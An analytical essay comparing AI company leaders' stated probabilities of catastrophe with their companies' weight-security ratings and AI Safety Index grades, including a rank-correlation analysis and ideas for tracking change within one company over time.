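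Sam Altman's statements are harder to convert into a probability, and they have changed over the years. In 2015 he said AI would "probably, most likely" lead to the end of the world. In 2025 he wrote that living through the arrival of superhuman AI would feel "impressive but manageable." Scribner reports that in September 2026 he told Axios that models were becoming superhuman in many capabilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters."

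Shendruk argues that none of these numbers is backed by data. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10–20%, largely agrees. He told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess." If so, the difference between Musk's figure and Amodei's means too little to rank leaders by. But a gut feeling is still a belief, and someone who felt that their house had a one-in-ten chance of burning down would buy a smoke alarm.

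### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The security ratings in the news cover only OpenAI and Anthropic, while the AI Safety Index grades all five developers and four others. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six domains, using company documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, each in the domains they knew best.

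The experts decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converts letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, averages the experts' grades within each domain, and then averages the six domains. Anthropic came first with 2.66 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 (C), Meta with 1.32 (D+) and xAI with 0.65 (F). The institute gives OpenAI a C in one place and a C+ in another. The C is consistent with its practice of rounding down, which also gave Anthropic a C+ instead of a B-.

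None of the 37 indicators measures how well a company protects its weights. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess companies' investments in this protection because they rarely disclose them. The closest indicator is one of the four in the Safety Frameworks domain. It covers containment, meaning control over access to models, along with safeguards against misuse and several other topics. The experts mostly judged published policies, so a good grade is better evidence that a company has made detailed commitments than that its data centers are secure.

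Disclosure also affects the grades. Five of the nine companies answered the survey, and xAI, which had answered in earlier years, did not. Answering it is one of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain. Companies also score higher in that domain if their leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. Comparing leaders' warnings with the overall grades would be partly circular, because the warnings help raise those grades. The Safety Frameworks grade mostly avoids this problem.

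The survey also asked companies how far they had implemented their frameworks. Google DeepMind answered "fully," Anthropic and Meta "substantially," and OpenAI said it was still implementing its framework, a year after publishing the version in force. The institute could not verify these answers. Google DeepMind's answer covers only what its policy requires for the risks it has detected, so it doesn't mean the company has reached the highest level in its framework.

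### Five companies in one table

A blank cell in the table means that the rating is unknown. The grades are for Safety Frameworks only.

| Company and leader | Latest figure or nearest wording | Event it covers | Security rating | Security its framework aims at | Index grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Dario Amodei | 25% (September 2025) | Things go "really, really badly" | At or just below SL3 (Faisal) | ASL-3 alone; roughly SL4 for the most capable models if the whole industry does the same (2026) | B- |
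| OpenAI, Sam Altman | "we are just sailing in unknown waters" (September 2026) | None specified | At or just below SL3 (Faisal) | A standard for High models that doesn't name the attackers (2025) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis | Unclear "how controllable" superintelligence will be (2025) | Loss of control | | SL2 or better for misuse, SL3 for models that speed up AI research, SL4 for models that automate it (2026) | C |
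| xAI, Elon Musk | 10–20% (2024); AI "could kill us all" (2026) | AI "goes bad"; extinction | | Stopping a motivated non-state actor (2025) | D |
| Meta, Mark Zuckerberg | Deception by AI is among "longer-term theoretical risks" (2024) | Loss of control | | Whatever is technically feasible and "commercially practicable" (2025) | C- |

Amodei gave his figure on stage at the Axios event, and Altman spoke in an interview with Axios. The Future of Life Institute traces Hassabis's remark to Lex Fridman's podcast and Zuckerberg's remark to Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Musk gave his 2026 warning to jurors in his lawsuit against OpenAI, where he had an obvious interest in sounding alarmed.

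Sources differ slightly on even the two known security ratings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) and Faisal both put the two companies at or just below SL3, but Mehta puts both below it.

### Do more worried leaders have better security?

Anthropic is the only company in the table with both a numerical probability and a security rating, and one company isn't enough to show a correlation. A probability from Altman wouldn't help much, because OpenAI has the same security rating as Anthropic.

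The Safety Frameworks grades cover all five companies, in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Suppose we rank their leaders from most to least alarmed as Amodei, Musk, Altman, Hassabis and Zuckerberg, though the order of the last three is debatable. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for a perfect reversal. It uses the squared difference between each company's two ranks. xAI's ranks differ by three, which adds 9, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each differ by one, for a total of 12. For five companies, the correlation is 1 − (6 × 12)/(5 × 24), or 0.4.

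Chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, in one direction or the other, about 52% of the time, because 62 of the 120 possible rankings of five companies give one. If Hassabis is more worried than Altman, the correlation falls to 0.3.

xAI spoils the pattern. Musk has given one of the highest figures of any company leader, and his company has the lowest grade of the five. Without xAI the two rankings would match perfectly. But with four companies, chance produces a perfect match or a perfect reversal in 2 cases out of 24, or about 8%. There is also no good reason to leave xAI out except that it doesn't fit.

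Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. With five companies and no ties, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal between the two rankings meets that standard, since chance produces one of those in 2 of the 120 possible orderings, or about 1.7%. If two neighboring companies swap places in one ranking, chance would produce a result at least as strong in 10 of the 120, or about 8%. So even if leaders' fears completely determined security, one small mistake by an assessor could make the result insignificant.

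Ties make this worse, and they are likely because RAND's scale has so few levels. Suppose three of the companies were at SL3 and two at SL2. There are only ten ways to divide five companies like that. Even if the three most worried leaders ran the three SL3 companies, a pattern that neat, or its exact opposite, would occur by chance one time in five.

Adding the other companies in the Index would enlarge the sample but make the comparison less fair. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, says that warnings about extreme risks are often "distraction tactics," and his company got an F for Safety Frameworks. Mistral hadn't published a framework, so the F doesn't measure how well the company guards its weights, although the grade fits the theory that unworried leaders neglect safety.

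### Is any company's protection in proportion to its leader's figure?

A leader's stated probability can be set beside the company's own security rating without comparing companies, but only if we know how much of the danger the leader has in mind depends on theft. Suppose, for illustration, that theft of Anthropic's weights accounts for half a percentage point of Amodei's 25%, and that moving from SL3 to SL4 would halve that part. The better security would then reduce the chance of a very bad outcome by a quarter of a percentage point. That would save 20 million lives on average if the outcome is human extinction, or 20,000 if it is a disaster that kills 8 million people.

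Both figures would justify spending a lot, but they differ by a factor of a thousand, and "really, really badly" could mean either. The share of the risk that depends on theft could also be far smaller than a fiftieth, especially if Amodei mostly fears losing control of models that never leave his company's data centers.

Company leaders' estimates would be more useful if they were asked about specific dangers. Scribner reproduces results from an expert survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland that asked about several dangers separately. The experts gave a 21% chance of catastrophic harm from cyberattacks and weapons between 2025 and 2030 if AI companies carry on as they are. A similar estimate from a company leader would be a much better guide to how well the company should guard its weights, because a thief could use a stolen model for these purposes.

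An easier test for Anthropic is whether it meets its own standard, since that doesn't depend on what Amodei's 25% means. The company recommends SL4 for the most capable models, but its own security falls short of that level. Cost could explain the shortfall as well as insincerity could.

The mismatch at xAI is visible without a security rating. Musk has said there is up to a one-in-five chance of AI going bad, yet xAI's 2025 framework didn't aim to stop states from stealing its models. His defenders could reply that he worries more about losing control of AI than about theft, since he has said that AI will be in charge instead of humans in the long term. But then xAI should be working hard on keeping its models under control, and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. That may be partly because xAI didn't answer the institute's survey. Still,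 the company looks weak against both theft and loss of control, which is harder to reconcile with Musk's figure than weakness against only one.

Zuckerberg sounds the least worried about extinction, but he has most clearly described the danger that weight security is meant to prevent. In the 2024 interview he said he stayed up at night "worrying more about an untrustworthy actor having the super strong AI," such as an adversarial government. He favored giving models to everyone so that no single actor would have an advantage, although that worry on its own would be an argument for securing the weights.

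### Other differences between the companies

Even if security ratings perfectly matched leaders' stated probabilities, the match could have another cause. Google DeepMind would benefit from Google's long experience with state hackers whatever Hassabis believed, while OpenAI and Anthropic had to build their security organizations within a few years. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which has long worked for the US government and has presumably been a target for spies.

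At Google, it isn't obvious whose belief should count. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, but Sundar Pichai runs Google and has more control over spending. Pichai said in 2025 that he was optimistic about p(doom) scenarios but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high," according to Axios. The Future of Life Institute notes that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews and that Google's leaders don't.

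Government customers may also affect security, because they can require better protection as a condition of buying. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military uses of their models, but between 2024 and 2026 all four sought defense work. A company with such customers might guard its weights well even if its leader put p(doom) at zero. Five companies are far too few to separate the effects of fear, size, parent companies and customers.

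### Change within one company

Following one company over time avoids several of these problems. Its parent stays the same, and so usually does its leader, who probably means roughly the same thing by "badly" each year. If the company's security improved soon after its leader became more worried, or soon after its models became more dangerous, that would be better evidence than any ranking of five companies.

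Security at OpenAI and Anthropic does not seem to have followed their leaders' public fears very closely. The Future of Life Institute says Altman's statements have become slightly more optimistic over time, and his 2025 essay was much calmer than his 2023 warnings. Yet OpenAI tightened its security considerably in 2024 and 2025. Either his public tone is a poor guide to what he believes, or something else, such as competition from DeepSeek, led OpenAI to tighten security.

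Amodei's stated probability rose only from 10–20% in 2023 to 25% in 2025, and since he was guessing, he may not have changed his mind at all. Anthropic's security improved far more in those years than such a small change could explain. The growing abilities of its models and its growing revenue are better explanations.

Fear of a model and revenue from it are hard to separate as causes of tighter security because they usually rise together, but a company often learns from internal tests that a model is dangerous before any customer has paid for it. If the company immediately cut the number of people who could copy that model's weights, and hadn't done so for an equally promising model that passed the tests, fear would explain the change better than revenue. Anthropic's Model 2, which the company doesn't plan to sell, could be a good case. If Anthropic guards it more strictly than the models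 it sells, protecting sales is unlikely to be the motive, though the company might also want to keep its methods from competitors.

A second company would help rule out changes that affected the whole industry. Suppose that 400 people at each of two developers can copy the weights. One leader becomes much more worried, and a year later only 100 people at that company can copy them. At the other company, where the leader's views haven't changed, 300 people still can. The industry's general improvement would account for about 100 of the 300 people who lost access at the first company, and the leader's change of mind might explain the other 200. Counting people works better here than using RAND's levels, because the steps between the levels aren't equal.

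Strong security takes years to build, so an observer should also compare when the leader changed their mind with when the company approved a hardened data center, not when it opened.
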